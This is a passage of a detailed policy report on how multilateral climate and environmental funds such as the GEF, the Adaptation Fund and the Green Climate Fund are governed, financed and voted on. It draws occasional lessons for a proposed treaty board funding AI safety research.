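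The new round's $4.5 billion is about 15% less than the $5.3 billion raised in the previous round, before adjusting for inflation. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that delegates in Yerevan cited a fall of 27%. That is close to the gap between the April pledges and the previous round, so later pledges seem to have made up part of the loss. Over four years, the new total provides about $1.1 billion a year for the GEF's five fields of work, or about $225 million each if divided evenly. That is close to the $232 million a year that the Multilateral Fund's new budget provides for one treaty.

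### Funds with a council in name

The climate conference created two more funds in 2001. The Least Developed Countries Fund helps the poorest countries adapt to climate change, and the Special Climate Change Fund pays for adaptation in a wider group of developing countries. Each fund formally has its own council, but both councils consist of the members of the GEF's Council. They finish one fund's business and then meet as the council of the other, with the same secretariat and trustee. Climate negotiators later gave the Adaptation Fund its own board instead.

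Separate funds still let contributors support adaptation without adding to the GEF's main fund, and the Council cannot move that money into forests or chemicals. But money raised outside the replenishment can be less reliable. The UNFCCC reports that nine governments pledged about $179 million to the two funds in 2023. The climate conference held no pledging session in 2024 because too few governments wanted to pledge, and it held none in 2025 either.

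In fiscal year 2024, the two funds still approved a record $407 million for 36 projects, mostly from earlier contributions. New money for 2026–2030 came only in November 2026, when Belgium and Germany pledged a combined €68 million, according to the GEF. A board that approved three-year AI research projects under these conditions could have commitments but no new income, so it would need either a reserve or a rule to commit only money it already has.

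The Global Biodiversity Framework Fund, which opened in 2023, follows the same pattern. The biodiversity conference had asked for a fund with its own equitable governing body, and the GEF set up a council whose members came from the GEF's Council. By February 2025, governments had contributed about $382 million, and the Convention on Biological Diversity regretted that companies and philanthropists had given nothing. Six contributors added just over $60 million in Yerevan, according to Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity*.

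The conference has influenced some of this fund's priorities. It welcomed an "aspirational" target of 20% for work by Indigenous peoples and local communities. It also asked the GEF and the fund's council to consider multi-year pledges and a voluntary scale of contributions. Such a scale would bring the fund closer to the ozone model, but the conference could only ask them to consider it.

An AI treaty could create a separate council for safety compute and still leave the host organisation's members in control. To judge whether the council is independent, negotiators should ask who appoints its members and whether anyone could outvote the host's members.

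### The argument over a separate biodiversity fund

Many developing countries were dissatisfied with the arrangement for the new fund. At the biodiversity conference in Cali in late 2024, African countries and Brazil were among those calling for a fund outside the GEF. The talks ran so late that too few delegates remained to make decisions, and the parties resumed in Rome in February 2025.

Supporters of a new fund wanted a permanent one whose board the conference of the parties could direct, without a voting rule that gives contributors veto power in proportion to what they have paid. They had a good legal argument. Under Article 21 of the biodiversity treaty, the financial mechanism functions "under the authority and guidance of" the conference, while the GEF's Instrument mentions only guidance. The treaty also names the GEF as an interim institution, a status it has now held for more than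 three decades.

They also argued that the GEF is too hard to use. Daniel Mukubi, an official in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's environment ministry, said that the GEF had approved one of his country's projects quickly, but the money was still unavailable more than a year later, according to UA.News' *COP17 agrees criteria for biodiversity financing institution*. One project is weak evidence about a fund this large, and the conference recognised in Rome that the GEF had become faster at paying out money. Still, repeated requests for simpler procedures since the 1990s suggest that his complaint is common.

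The European Union, Japan, Canada and other contributors replied that they preferred to improve the GEF. They argued that a new fund would take years to build, spend money on another secretariat and give countries another fund to apply to, with no guarantee of extra income.

The contributors are probably right about income. A new board could change who approves grants, but governments would still decide how much to give. The Cali Fund is a discouraging example. The parties set it up outside the GEF to collect voluntary payments from companies that use genetic data from nature, such as drug makers. It was meant to raise at least $1 billion a year, but had pledges of only $10,000 at the end of the Yerevan conference, according to the campaign group WWF, quoted by Common Dreams. The comparison is imperfect because that fund relies on companies, and governments might be more generous to a new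 public fund.

But the legal argument does not depend on income. A conference could reasonably prefer controlling a smaller fund to advising a larger one. Whether developing countries would benefit depends on how much smaller the fund would be, and neither side has a reliable estimate.

In Rome, the parties postponed the choice. They agreed to set criteria for a permanent financial mechanism at the next conference and to choose an institution later. The Yerevan conference adopted the criteria in October 2026. It left open whether the treaty will have a new fund after 2030 or continue with existing institutions, according to *Cop17*, a report in the Swedish environmental magazine Miljö & Utveckling. The next conference, in Quito in 2028, is due to take up that question. Meanwhile, the parties will review the existing arrangements, including the GEF and its biodiversity fund, according to *COP17*,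 a report on the Vietnamese news site Soha.

The parties also argued over who should pay. Developed countries had missed their target of $20 billion a year by 2025, and some major economies wanted emerging economies to contribute. Carbon Brief reports that the parties agreed to a voluntary process in which countries that want to join the list of donors can "signal interest" in confidential consultations before the Quito conference. Kenya described the result as having "no major winner or loser".

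The GEF's tenth replenishment begins in July 2030, and contributors will start negotiating it well before then. If the parties choose a new fund in 2028, they will have less than two years to create its board, find a trustee and persuade contributors to move their money. If the new fund isn't ready in time, they may have to extend the GEF's interim role again.

### Who holds the six powers

The treaty bodies' strongest power over the GEF is that each conference can give its treaty's business to another institution. The conferences cannot dismiss a Council member or cancel a grant, but the GEF has good reason to listen to one that is considering leaving. The threat works best before contributors have made their pledges, because a conference that leaves cannot take the existing money with it. It would be even weaker with a compute pool, because the host would keep the machines and the departing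 parties would have to buy new ones.

| Power | Holder | What a treaty body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | The conferences decide policies, priorities and eligibility; the Council writes the operating rules and the allocation formula | Send guidance, which the Council must follow but also interprets |
| Choosing and removing board members | Constituencies of participating states | Send its executive secretary to speak at Council meetings, without a vote |
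| Determining income | Contributors, in a replenishment every four years | Report its needs and encourage pledges |
| Approving allocations | The Council approves work programmes; the chief executive and the agencies approve final projects | Ask the Council to explain or reconsider a project |
| Releasing the money | The World Bank as trustee pays the agencies, which pay for the projects | Complain about delays |
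| Reversing decisions or replacing the board | The Council can review projects; changes to the Instrument need the Council, the Assembly, the World Bank, UNDP and UNEP | Move its treaty's business to another institution |

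## The Adaptation Fund

The Adaptation Fund pays for sea defences, flood warnings, drought-resistant farming and similar work in developing countries. The GEF and the World Bank supply its services, but its own board, not the GEF Council, approves its grants. An AI safety board that relied on an older institution for services would have much the same structure.

### Why developing countries kept the GEF Council out

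Governments agreed to create the fund in 2001 while settling the rules of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that limited developed countries' emissions. The fund was to work under the "guidance" of the protocol's parties, according to a board paper (Adaptation Fund, 2026). The 2001 decision also required that an institution already running the climate treaty's financial mechanism manage the fund, and the GEF was the only one. If the parties had done nothing more, the GEF Council would have taken charge of the fund.

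Developing countries objected to the Global Environment Facility (GEF) running the fund. The GEF's double majority gives large contributors a veto. The United States had a lot of voting weight there but never joined the Kyoto Protocol, so it would have helped govern the fund of a treaty it had rejected. The GEF also paid mainly for benefits to the global environment, whereas adaptation projects such as sea walls mainly benefit local people. Countries could get GEF money only through agencies such as the World Bank and UNDP.

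Their best argument was that no government would be donating the fund's main income, so none could claim extra votes for it. That income was to come from a levy on carbon credits earned by projects in developing countries.

Developed countries preferred the GEF because it already had trained staff and working accounts. They had a point about speed, since the new board did not approve its first projects until 2010.

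In Nairobi in 2006, the parties agreed that the governing body would have a majority from developing countries and one vote per member. They settled the rest in Bali in December 2007, in Decision 1/CMP.3. The decision put a new Adaptation Fund Board in charge and invited the GEF to serve as interim secretariat and the World Bank as interim trustee, according to a background note by the Adaptation Fund (2008). The board would work "under the authority and guidance" of the Kyoto parties and be "fully accountable" to them, according to the UNFCCC. The parties had added "authority" to the 2001 wording.

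Contributors therefore got the institutions they trusted, but only as service providers. In 2008 the parties themselves adopted the memorandum with the GEF Council and the World Bank's terms as trustee, which the UNFCCC reproduces in a draft of the decision. Both appointments were interim, but the parties renewed the GEF's role in 2016 for another three years, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Adaptation Fund Board*, and both institutions still held their posts in 2026.

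### Sixteen seats

The 2007 decision divides most of the seats by region and the rest by type of country. Annex I of the 1992 climate treaty lists the countries then considered industrialised, including Russia and much of eastern Europe.

| Group | Seats | Seats held by developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2 | 2 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 2 | Usually 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 2 |
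| Eastern Europe | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Western Europe and others | 2 | 0 |
| Small island developing states | 1 | 1 |
| Least developed countries | 1 | 1 |
| Other Annex I countries | 2 | 0 |
| Other countries outside Annex I | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | Usually 10 to 12 |

The range exists because some eastern European countries, such as Armenia and Albania, are outside Annex I. Each member has an alternate from the same group who can take part when the member is absent.

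Nine members make a quorum. The board tries for consensus first. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present, with one vote each, or 11 votes when all 16 attend. The ten developing-country members are one vote short of that, but if a country outside Annex I holds one of the eastern European seats, its vote can give them a majority of 11 without any developed country's support. If one developed-country member is absent, ten votes out of 15 are enough.

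Six members can block a decision when everyone attends, so the developed countries can usually stop a grant, but only if nearly all of them vote together. On the ozone fund's Executive Committee, four of their seven members are enough.

The groups nominate candidates, and the parties elect them for two-year terms. The board can fill a vacancy between the parties' meetings, as it did in March 2026 when it replaced one member from the Philippines with another (Adaptation Fund, *Appointment of Board Member representing Non-Annex I Parties*, 2026).

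### Direct access

The fund's best-known innovation is direct access, which lets a national institution receive and manage the money without an international agency in between. A government first nominates a body, such as a ministry, development bank or environmental trust. An accreditation panel then checks whether that body can keep proper accounts, manage projects and deal with fraud, and the board decides whether to accredit it. The accredited body can submit a project with the government's endorsement. If the board approves the project, it signs an agreement with the body and instructs the World Bank to pay, usually in instalments that depend on progress reports.

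In 2010, Senegal's Centre de Suivi Écologique, an environmental monitoring centre, became the first accredited national body. It received about $8.6 million to protect coastal towns from erosion. Countries can still choose an international agency, but in December 2010 the board limited these agencies to half of the available money so that they wouldn't use it up before national bodies were ready.

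Direct access leaves more control and experience in the recipient country, along with the fees an agency would have charged. It also favours governments that already have a capable institution to nominate. The parties' decision in UNFCCC (2012) mentions a series of workshops to help countries through accreditation, which suggests that many found it hard. Accreditation shows that an institution can manage money, but not that its projects will protect people. Other climate funds later adopted direct access.

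The board needed legal capacity to pay national bodies directly, because it would have to sign contracts with them and might have to go to court if money disappeared. A board that deals only with international agencies can leave most of the legal work to them, since an agency can sign contracts in its own name and take responsibility for a project. But a decision by treaty parties doesn't automatically make a committee a legal person in any country's courts.

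Under the 2007 decision, the board was to have the legal capacity it needed, and Germany and Barbados both offered to provide it. The board chose Germany, which granted it legal capacity in 2011. The result is an odd arrangement in which the board is a legal person under German law, its staff work for the GEF in Washington, and the World Bank holds the money in trust. Germany is also one of the fund's largest contributors. It has no obvious reason to use its position as leverage, but creating the legal person in the treaty itself would be safer.

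An AI board would face the same problem sooner. Before any researcher logged in, it would need enforceable contracts with the data centre's operator and with any developer whose model weights it wanted to study.

### A levy that lost nearly all its value

The fund's levy applied to the Clean Development Mechanism, Kyoto's system for earning carbon credits in developing countries. A wind farm in India that avoided a tonne of carbon dioxide could earn one credit, and a European power company could buy that credit and count it towards its own emissions limit. Except for projects in the least developed countries, each time the mechanism issued credits, it put 2% of them in the fund's account. The World Bank then sold the fund's credits.

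This kind of income protects a board from pressure from its contributors. No parliament had to approve the money each year, and a government that disliked a grant couldn't respond by cutting its payment.

Credits sold for more than €20 in mid-2008, roughly €10 to €15 through most of 2009 and 2010, and less than €1 by the end of 2012. The main buyers were European companies, which needed fewer credits because the recession had reduced their emissions. Projects kept producing more credits, and from 2013 the European Union restricted which ones companies could use.

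Suppose the mechanism issues 500 million credits and the fund receives its 2%, or 10 million. Selling them raises €120 million at €12 each but only €4 million at €0.40, even though the levy rate is the same.

The World Bank raised roughly $190 million from the levy between the first sales in 2009 and the end of 2012, or about $50 million a year. Over the next ten years the levy added less than $30 million. In 2012 the parties extended it to Kyoto's two other trading systems, but this brought in very little because those systems depended on the same buyers.

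By 2015 the fund depended mostly on donations. A draft decision from that year, in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Adaptation Fund Board*, notes that low credit prices affect the fund's "ability to fulfil its mandate". It also welcomes $77 million from Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Sweden and the Walloon Region of Belgium.

The levy made the board independent of donors' yearly budgets but left it dependent on demand for credits, which mostly came from government rules. European governments restricted the credits for their own reasons, including doubts about whether some projects cut emissions. Those restrictions helped shrink the board's budget without a board vote or a decision by the treaty's parties.

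A levy on chip-hours might be more reliable. If each member's large data centres gave 2% of their chip-hours to a safety pool, researchers would use them directly, so a fall in the price of computing wouldn't reduce how much research they could do. Operators would have an incentive to give time on their oldest chips or during their quietest hours, so the treaty would need to specify the quality of the chip-hours as well as the quantity.

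### Full control of the grants, little control of the budget

The board sets a fundraising target each year, but contributors have never agreed to meet it. Governments announce most of their pledges at the annual climate conference.

| Year | Target | Pledges at the conference | Share of target | Projects in development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $120 million | $232.6 million | 194% | More than $300 million |
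| 2025 | $300 million | About $135 million | 45% | More than $1 billion |
| 2026 | $300 million | $50.2 million | 17% | Nearly $2.4 billion |

The Business Standard's *Adaptation fund raises record $232.6M in new pledges at COP26* gives the 2021 figures and the earlier record of $129 million, set in 2018. Down To Earth's *Global Adaptation Fund Board got less than half of minimally required funding* reports the 2025 figures and quotes campaigners who said contributors had missed the target for the third year in a row. For 2026, Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million* reports the pledges, and Jamaica Gleaner's *Earth Today* (2026) gives the value of projects in development.

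A few governments account for most of the change. Germany's pledge fell from about $70 million in 2025 to $11.1 million in 2026, which was around 70% of the fall in total pledges that year. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada pledged nothing in 2026. In 2021 their national governments together pledged about $79 million, more than all contributors pledged in 2026.

The board also has a target of $1.2 billion for 2026–2029. After the pledges in Antalya, it needs an average of about $383 million a year for the remaining three years. Governments can give money at any time of year, so the 2026 total may still rise, but most of the money normally arrives at the conference.

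Throughout this decline the board kept full control over its grants. At one meeting in October 2025 it approved 18 projects worth more than $125 million (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025). *COP31 resolves the Transition of the Adaptation Fund*, by the climate policy group Power Shift Africa, puts the money available for grants in late 2026 at $455 million. If the board approved $125 million at each of its two yearly meetings, this money would last less than two years without new income.

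A board in this position can choose which projects go first, but contributors decide how many it can approve. The treaty body hasn't solved this problem either. In 2024 the parties called for the fund's spending to triple by 2030, but two years later pledges were about a sixth of the board's yearly target.

Because money is scarce, the board has long limited how much each country can receive, originally to $10 million, so that more countries get funding. An Indian official told Down To Earth that India had not had a new project in nine years, apparently for lack of funds, though the limit was probably part of the reason too.

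Contributors have fewer votes at the Adaptation Fund than at the GEF, which may make the fund easier to drop when aid budgets shrink. The evidence for this is limited, though, and the voting rule can't explain the timing of the decline. The same board, with the same rule, raised nearly twice its target in 2021, and pledges then fell by 78% in five years. Contributors also cut their pledges to the GEF in 2026, though by much less.

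### The move to the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement has largely replaced Kyoto, and its own carbon market has a 5% levy for adaptation. In 2018 the parties to both treaties decided that the fund would serve only the Paris Agreement once money from the new levy became available. The decision, reproduced in a board paper by the Adaptation Fund (2022), says that the fund will work "under the guidance of, and be accountable to" the Paris parties, and again omits the word "authority".

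The change would also let more contributors help govern the fund. The United States had never joined Kyoto, and Canada had left it. At their 2021 conference, the parties confirmed that members of the Paris Agreement could sit on the board, according to the Adaptation Fund (2023). Both countries made their first national pledges at that conference, though the American pledge probably owed more to a change of government in Washington than to the prospect of a seat.

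The transition needed new trustee terms with the World Bank and a new memorandum with the GEF. In 2024 both groups of parties told the board to finish its share of the work "as a matter of priority" (Adaptation Fund, 2026), but the parties themselves soon became the main obstacle.

Countries disagreed about four seats on the fund's board, two for "Annex I" countries and two for countries outside it. Developed countries wanted to call them seats for "developed" and "developing" countries, as the Paris Agreement does. *Fight Over Adaptation Fund Matters to Continue at COP 31* (Palmuu, 2026) describes the talks in Bonn that June for Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally supports developing countries' positions. Switzerland said it wanted to change only the terminology, not the number or balance of seats. The European Union said that a fund couldn't depend on the convention's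 "rigid annexes" and that contributors had trouble getting seats. Russia, which is in Annex I but doesn't fit easily among the developed countries, called any change a red line.

Negotiators had already agreed on a text for the new trustee and secretariat arrangements. Developing countries wanted to adopt it separately, but the European Union, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Norway insisted on a single package that included the seats. Saudi Arabia asked the official running the talks whether the text had consensus. She said it did, but that governments disagreed about whether to link it to the seats. Kenya complained that "we are being pushed to no transition". Saudi Arabia did not want the arrangements "held hostage" to the seats, and Switzerland replied that the parties were collectively doing that by not engaging on membership.

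Both sides' tactics were somewhat inconsistent with their positions. If the new wording would not have changed the balance of the board, there was little reason to delay the levy over it or to refuse it. But countries may now want to classify themselves differently than they did in 1992, and one seat can decide a vote on the board, so nobody wanted to leave the category open.

The developed countries had no majority on the board, but they could block the transition in the treaty body, which works by consensus. A board that answers to a treaty body is exposed to that body's disputes, and this dispute put the board's future income at risk.

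The parties agreed at their November 2026 conference in Antalya to move the fund to the Paris Agreement and give it a 17-member board with a majority from developing countries, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Power Shift Africa puts that majority at 10 or 11 seats. If the two-thirds rule carries over, a full board of 17 will need 12 votes to pass a decision. Eleven developing-country members, who could outvote the others on the old board, would then need one more vote.

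The board still has to complete the legal work. In its draft text of June 2026, the UNFCCC asks the board to "develop and conclude" the new terms with the World Bank, whereas in 2008 the parties adopted the terms themselves. This gives the board more responsibility for its own services, although the World Bank must still agree to the terms. The move will be complete only when the trustee has sold the first credits from the new levy and the fund has received the money.

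The higher rate doesn't guarantee more money. At $10 a credit, a 5% levy would raise $300 million only if the new market issued 600 million credits a year, more than the Clean Development Mechanism ever did. At $50 a credit, 120 million would be enough, but the fund controls neither the price nor the volume. According to Power Shift Africa, the Antalya decision only "invites" developed countries to contribute beyond the levy and doesn't address the fund's chronic shortfall.

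### Who holds the six powers

The table below does not include the GEF Council, although the fund depends on the GEF's staff. If the Council withdrew them, the board would keep its formal powers but would struggle to process applications until it found another host.

| Power | Holder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | The parties decide overall policy and eligibility; the board writes the detailed guidelines | Two groups of parties share this power until the transition is complete |
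| Choosing and removing board members | Groups of countries nominate and the parties elect; the board fills vacancies between meetings | Disputes over which countries qualify for a seat |
| Determining income | Carbon markets set the value of the levy; governments choose their own pledges | The board can set targets but cannot make anyone meet them |
| Approving allocations | The board, by two-thirds if consensus fails | The money available |
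| Releasing the money | The World Bank, on the board's written direction | The Bank must consent to any change in its duties |
| Reversing decisions or replacing the board | The parties, who can change the board's composition and the fund's arrangements | A few governments can block a change by withholding consensus |

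## The Green Climate Fund and the loss and damage fund

Unlike the Adaptation Fund, which borrows its staff from the GEF, the Green Climate Fund (GCF) hires its own, so no host organisation's council oversees its board. Governments agreed to create the GCF in 2010 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change, and it is now the largest multilateral climate fund. By October 2025, it had approved $19.3 billion for 336 projects in 134 countries (Climate Funds Update, 2026).

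The newer loss and damage fund pays for harm from climate change that countries did not or could not prevent. Its board is formally about as independent as the Green Climate Fund's, but its staff work inside the World Bank, which many of the countries it serves did not want as a host.

### Equal seats and yearly guidance

The GCF board has 24 members, 12 from developed and 12 from developing countries, with one vote each. Groups of countries choose their own members, and the climate conference neither elects nor endorses them. Each side supplies one co-chair.

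The Green Climate Fund "is accountable to and functions under the guidance of" the conference. In practice, the conference gives guidance on policies, programme priorities and eligibility, and the board takes "appropriate actions" in response and reports back every year. But the board has "full responsibility for funding decisions", according to the notes to the fund's 2018 accounts.

The conference can therefore ask for more spending on adaptation and complain publicly if the board ignores it, but it cannot choose a project, cancel a grant or dismiss a board member. At the GEF, it can at least ask the Council to reconsider a project. A developing country that has been refused money by the GCF can complain to the fund's independent redress office. But under the Green Climate Fund's *Guidelines to facilitate Board consideration of IRM reports on reconsideration requests* (2021), the office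 sends its report to the same board that refused the money.

Guidance from the conference also cannot create income. In 2024, the conference called for the climate funds, including the GCF, to triple their yearly outflows from 2022 levels by 2030. The GCF approved $1.42 billion in 2022, so if outflows means approvals, it would need to approve about $4.3 billion a year. Climate Funds Update gives the board's current target as $2.7 billion to $3 billion. *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Ghana's Antwi-Boasiako Amoah asked at a July 2026 board meeting, "why are we afraid to accept decisions that the COP has made". Members from contributor countries cited the pressure on their own budgets.

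The board has discretion within its budget. Bose (2019), in *Green Fund Board agrees on procedure for decision-making in the absence of consensus*, recalls that in 2018 it cut a requested grant of $9.8 million to $2 million. In 2019, by contrast, it approved a package of mostly loans for women farmers in Ghana and encouraged the agency to seek a larger grant component.

A panel of outside experts also reviews proposals before the board decides, and it can be stricter than the board. In mid-2021 the secretariat endorsed seven projects, the panel endorsed four of them, and the board approved those four. An AI safety board would probably need a similar panel, since few diplomats can judge a proposal to study a model's inner workings. The choice of panel members would then matter nearly as much as the choice of board members.

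### The July 2018 meeting

The Green Climate Fund's founding document, the Governing Instrument, requires the board to decide by consensus and to develop a procedure for cases where consensus fails. The board had not agreed on a procedure by July 2018, so any member could veto any decision.

The board met in Songdo, South Korea, on 1 July. Paul Oquist of Nicaragua, the developing countries' co-chair, was absent because of unrest at home, so Lennart Båge of Sweden ran the meeting alone. Developing-country members complained that the co-chairs had not consulted them properly on the agenda, and the board took nearly two days to agree on one, according to Climate Home News' *Board meeting turns 'toxic' as UN climate fund runs low*. Geoffrey Okamoto, the American member, called the board "dysfunctional and toxic". Zaheer Fakir of South Africa blamed the co-chairs' preparation.

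The fund's finances made the quarrel worse. It had $2.8 billion left to allocate from its first round of contributions. The United States was withholding $2 billion it had promised, and exchange-rate changes had reduced the value of the pledges by about $1 billion since 2014. The board therefore needed to start a replenishment, and members discussed it for more than 24 hours of recorded sessions.

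Contributors wanted a review of the fund's performance before they pledged more. A handful of developing countries wanted an outside firm to conduct it, while most members thought the fund's own independent evaluator should. Contributors also wanted the board to settle long-delayed policies. Okamoto said the replenishment should be "donor-driven". This was poorly received on a board where developed and developing countries hold equal seats, particularly because Okamoto's government did not intend to pay.

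At earlier meetings the board had usually approved a batch of projects at the last minute and put off the difficult policies. This time the members from Canada, Finland and the United States refused to do that, according to Climate Home News' *8 takeaways from the Green Climate Fund meltdown*. The meeting ended on 4 July with no projects approved, which delayed eleven proposals worth nearly $1 billion, including solar panels in Tonga and water management in the Guatemalan highlands.

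The board agreed on a plan for managing its remaining money but accredited no new partners, according to the Green Climate Fund (2018). The fund's executive director, Howard Bamsey, resigned at the end of the meeting, citing personal reasons. The members left without considering any funding proposals, according to a London School of Economics commentary (LSE, 2018). Under a consensus rule, members who care about another issue can hold up everything on the agenda, including projects that nobody opposes.

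The harm from the board's disagreements was mostly delay. In October 2018, in Bahrain, the Green Climate Fund's board approved $1.03 billion of projects and started the process of raising new money. It still couldn't agree on a voting rule, according to the development news site Devex.

### How the board got a voting rule

In 2014 contributors first asked for votes linked to their payments, and developing countries refused. The Green Climate Fund secretariat's *Decision-making Procedures for the Board in the Absence of Consensus* (2015) reviewed the voting systems of other institutions, but the board remained deadlocked.

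By 2019 the fund needed new money, and developed countries made their contributions conditional on a voting rule, according to *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting* (Bose, 2019). Some developing countries also had reasons to want one. In 2018 the American board member had blocked a Chinese project, as Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects* reports, and some of the countries most exposed to climate change wanted money to move faster. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran opposed the rule longest.

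The co-chairs proposed a threshold of two-thirds of the whole board and two-thirds of each side. The United States wanted 75% of the board. Egypt wanted any three members of one side to be able to stop a policy, while China and France preferred a lower threshold. Eight members negotiated until about 3 a.m. on 9 July 2019, when they reached the compromise that became decision B.23/03.

Jeremiah Sokan of Liberia pointed out a weakness in the compromise, which lets four members from one side block a decision. The least developed countries have only one seat, so they would need three allies. Under the old veto, a group with one seat could block a decision alone, just as the United States could.

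### The procedure, step by step

The Green Climate Fund's board may vote only as a "last resort", according to the fund's *Report on the activities of the Co-Chairs* (2019). Before a vote, the co-chairs must consult all members and their alternates. Members who dislike a proposal can still let it through, for example by recording a reservation or leaving the room.

The co-chairs then decide jointly whether the board has exhausted all efforts at consensus. They consider how long members have discussed the matter, how many still object and whether the decision is urgent. If a member objects to their conclusion, the board votes, and the conclusion stands only if four-fifths of the members present and voting confirm it. This step could have caused trouble in July 2018, because the co-chairs must act together and one was absent.

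In the main vote, the co-chairs put forward the version of the text they think has the most support. Members vote simultaneously for or against, or abstain. The proposal passes if at least four-fifths of those present and voting support it, unless four or more developed-country members or four or more developing-country members vote against it. Negotiators called this a "double lock". If all 24 members vote and 20 are in favour, the proposal passes only if the four opponents don't all come from the same group.

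The board cannot use the procedure for some decisions, which still need consensus:

- policies that deny particular developing countries access to any of the fund's financial instruments or terms
- contribution policies that allow restrictions by region or sector, in other words earmarks
- changes to the voting procedure or to the board's rules of procedure
- changes to the fund's arrangements with the climate conference, or decisions that conflict with them
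- the choice or relocation of the fund's headquarters
- closing the fund
- decisions between meetings, unless the board's other rules allow a vote

The ban on permitting earmarks by vote is the most useful of these rules to recipients. Graham and Serdaru found that wealthy states use earmarks where they cannot get weighted votes. Under the ban, a single developing-country member can block any policy that permits earmarks.

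Appointments follow a different procedure. Members cast secret ballots in rounds, dropping the least popular candidate each time, until one has two-thirds of the ballots. The board never learns the count, and it must then confirm the result by consensus. At first, a member whose candidate lost could refuse to join the consensus. The board closed this gap in 2022 with the Green Climate Fund's *B.32/10*. The co-chairs first consult the objector, who can record a reservation or stay away. If the objector does neither, the board uses the ordinary four-fifths vote, including the rule about four opponents from one side.

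### What happened when the board voted

The board used the procedure at its next meeting, in November 2019. The Green Climate Fund's *Board decisions* records 19 votes in favour, two against and one abstention on the Asian Development Bank's proposal of $100 million for the Shandong Green Development Fund in China. This was probably the project the United States had blocked. It was numbered 082, while the other full-length proposals at that meeting ran from 116 to 122, so it had evidently been waiting for some time. The board approved the other 12 proposals without a vote.

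A second vote, in 2021, split the board over whether consensus was still possible on a framework for measuring projects' results. The American member had asked the co-chairs to declare that it was impossible, but after more talks they decided that it was still possible. Developed-country members objected, and the fund's lawyers advised that the board had to vote on the co-chairs' conclusion (Bose, 2021, *Green Fund Board wrangles over decision-making procedures*). Twelve members supported the co-chairs, eight opposed them and four abstained.

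The co-chairs were well short of four-fifths, but that did not mean four-fifths of the board thought the talks were over. Wael Aboulmagd of Egypt argued that the drafters had meant this vote as a check on co-chairs who wanted to end the talks, not on those who wanted to continue them. The text is ambiguous, since it refers to a determination of "whether" members have exhausted their efforts. But Egypt's reading is more practical, because the other can leave the board with no valid conclusion either way. A small group settled the framework itself on the last day, so the board never voted on it.

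The board also voted in closed session in March 2023 to appoint Mafalda Duarte as executive director. It still makes most decisions by consensus, sometimes with reservations. In 2021, for instance, the United States declined to support an energy programme that included Ethiopia, because of a domestic human rights law, but did not block the programme.

### Pledges, payments and the American withdrawal

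A government contributing to the GCF first announces a pledge, then signs an agreement and finally pays, often over several years. At the end of 2018, the fund's accounts showed about $2.5 billion in contributions recorded but not yet received.

Thirty-five contributors have pledged $10.64 billion for the current round, which covers 2024–2027. According to Climate Funds Update, they had signed agreements for about $9.64 billion by January 2026, and most of the remainder was due from Canada, France and Italy. The pledges are only slightly higher than the roughly $10 billion raised in the previous round, and they exclude what would have been the largest single contribution.

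| Date | What the United States did | Amount promised but unpaid afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Pledged $3 billion | $3 billion |
| By 2018 | Paid $1 billion and withheld the rest | $2 billion |
| 2023 | Paid another $1 billion, then pledged $3 billion for 2024–2027 | $4 billion |
| Early 2025 | Cancelled all outstanding pledges | None, because it had withdrawn the promises |
| January 2026 | Decided to leave the climate convention and gave up its board seat | None |

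The United States therefore paid $2 billion of the $6 billion it had promised. It kept its seat and its veto while it owed twice what it had paid, and it could still block China's project. Equal votes protect recipients from large contributors, but they also let a contributor stop paying without losing influence. When the United States left, the fund lost only the cancelled pledges, because it kept the money already paid.

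A donor can also cut its pledge after signing an agreement. Chatterjee reports that in 2026 the United Kingdom told the fund it would halve its pledge because it was cutting its aid budget. The UK had promised £1.62 billion, so the cut is worth about £810 million. It was not among the governments whose pledges were still unsigned in January.

The Green Climate Fund approved a record $3.25 billion in 2025 and began 2026 with authority to commit more than $4.1 billion. At its July meeting in Dushanbe, it approved only $369 million and, after an argument about who should pay, opened its next replenishment, for 2028–2031. The French member said that a fund that got two-thirds of its money from five countries was hard to defend to taxpayers. In a draft, the secretariat suggested seeking contributions from more sources and accepting guarantees as well as money.

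Developing-country members had the policy annex removed from the draft. They argued that developed countries have a treaty obligation to pay, and Pakistan's member insisted that contributors other than states should get no say in governing the fund. Annette Windmeisser of Germany replied that rejecting new sources "will make your countries poorer". She may be right about the income, but the members had reason to worry about what a bank or a philanthropist would ask for in return. The board postponed the contribution policies to no later than its first meeting of 2027. An AI board would face this argument early, because the companies with the most chips to offer would also be those whose models it tested.

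### Working without automatic immunities

The GCF is not covered by the World Bank's immunities, because the Bank is only its trustee. The GCF has an immunities agreement with South Korea, where it is headquartered, but it has had to negotiate with other governments one at a time. Until a country agrees, the GCF takes on more legal risk when it sends staff to inspect a project there or tries to recover a loan.

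The climate conference took up the problem in 2017, and the board's plan for 2019 still listed a proposal from the co-chairs as future work. By the end of February 2019, the board had approved about $5 billion of projects and paid out $442 million, or 9%. Excluding projects approved at the two most recent meetings, which had had little time to start, raises the share only to 12%.

These figures do not separate delays caused by missing immunities from those caused by slow contracts or the normal practice of paying in instalments, so they give an upper limit on the delay that missing immunities could explain. The fund made progress on its legal backlog in 2025, according to Climate Funds Update, but payments still lag behind approvals. The board's yearly target for payments, about $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion, is 40% of its target for approvals.

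### The loss and damage fund and its reluctant choice of host

Governments agreed to create the loss and damage fund in 2022 and approved its design in Dubai in November 2023. Its board has 26 members, 12 from developed countries and 14 from developing ones. The least developed countries and small island states have two seats each, compared with one each at the GCF. Like the GCF, the fund is accountable to the parties to the climate convention and takes guidance from them, but it also answers to the parties to the Paris Agreement.

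The board seeks consensus and, failing that, decides by four-fifths of the members present and voting. Negotiators wrote this fallback into the founding document, so the board did not have to spend years agreeing on one. The rule sets no separate limit of four opponents from one side, but each side has more than enough members to block a decision by itself.

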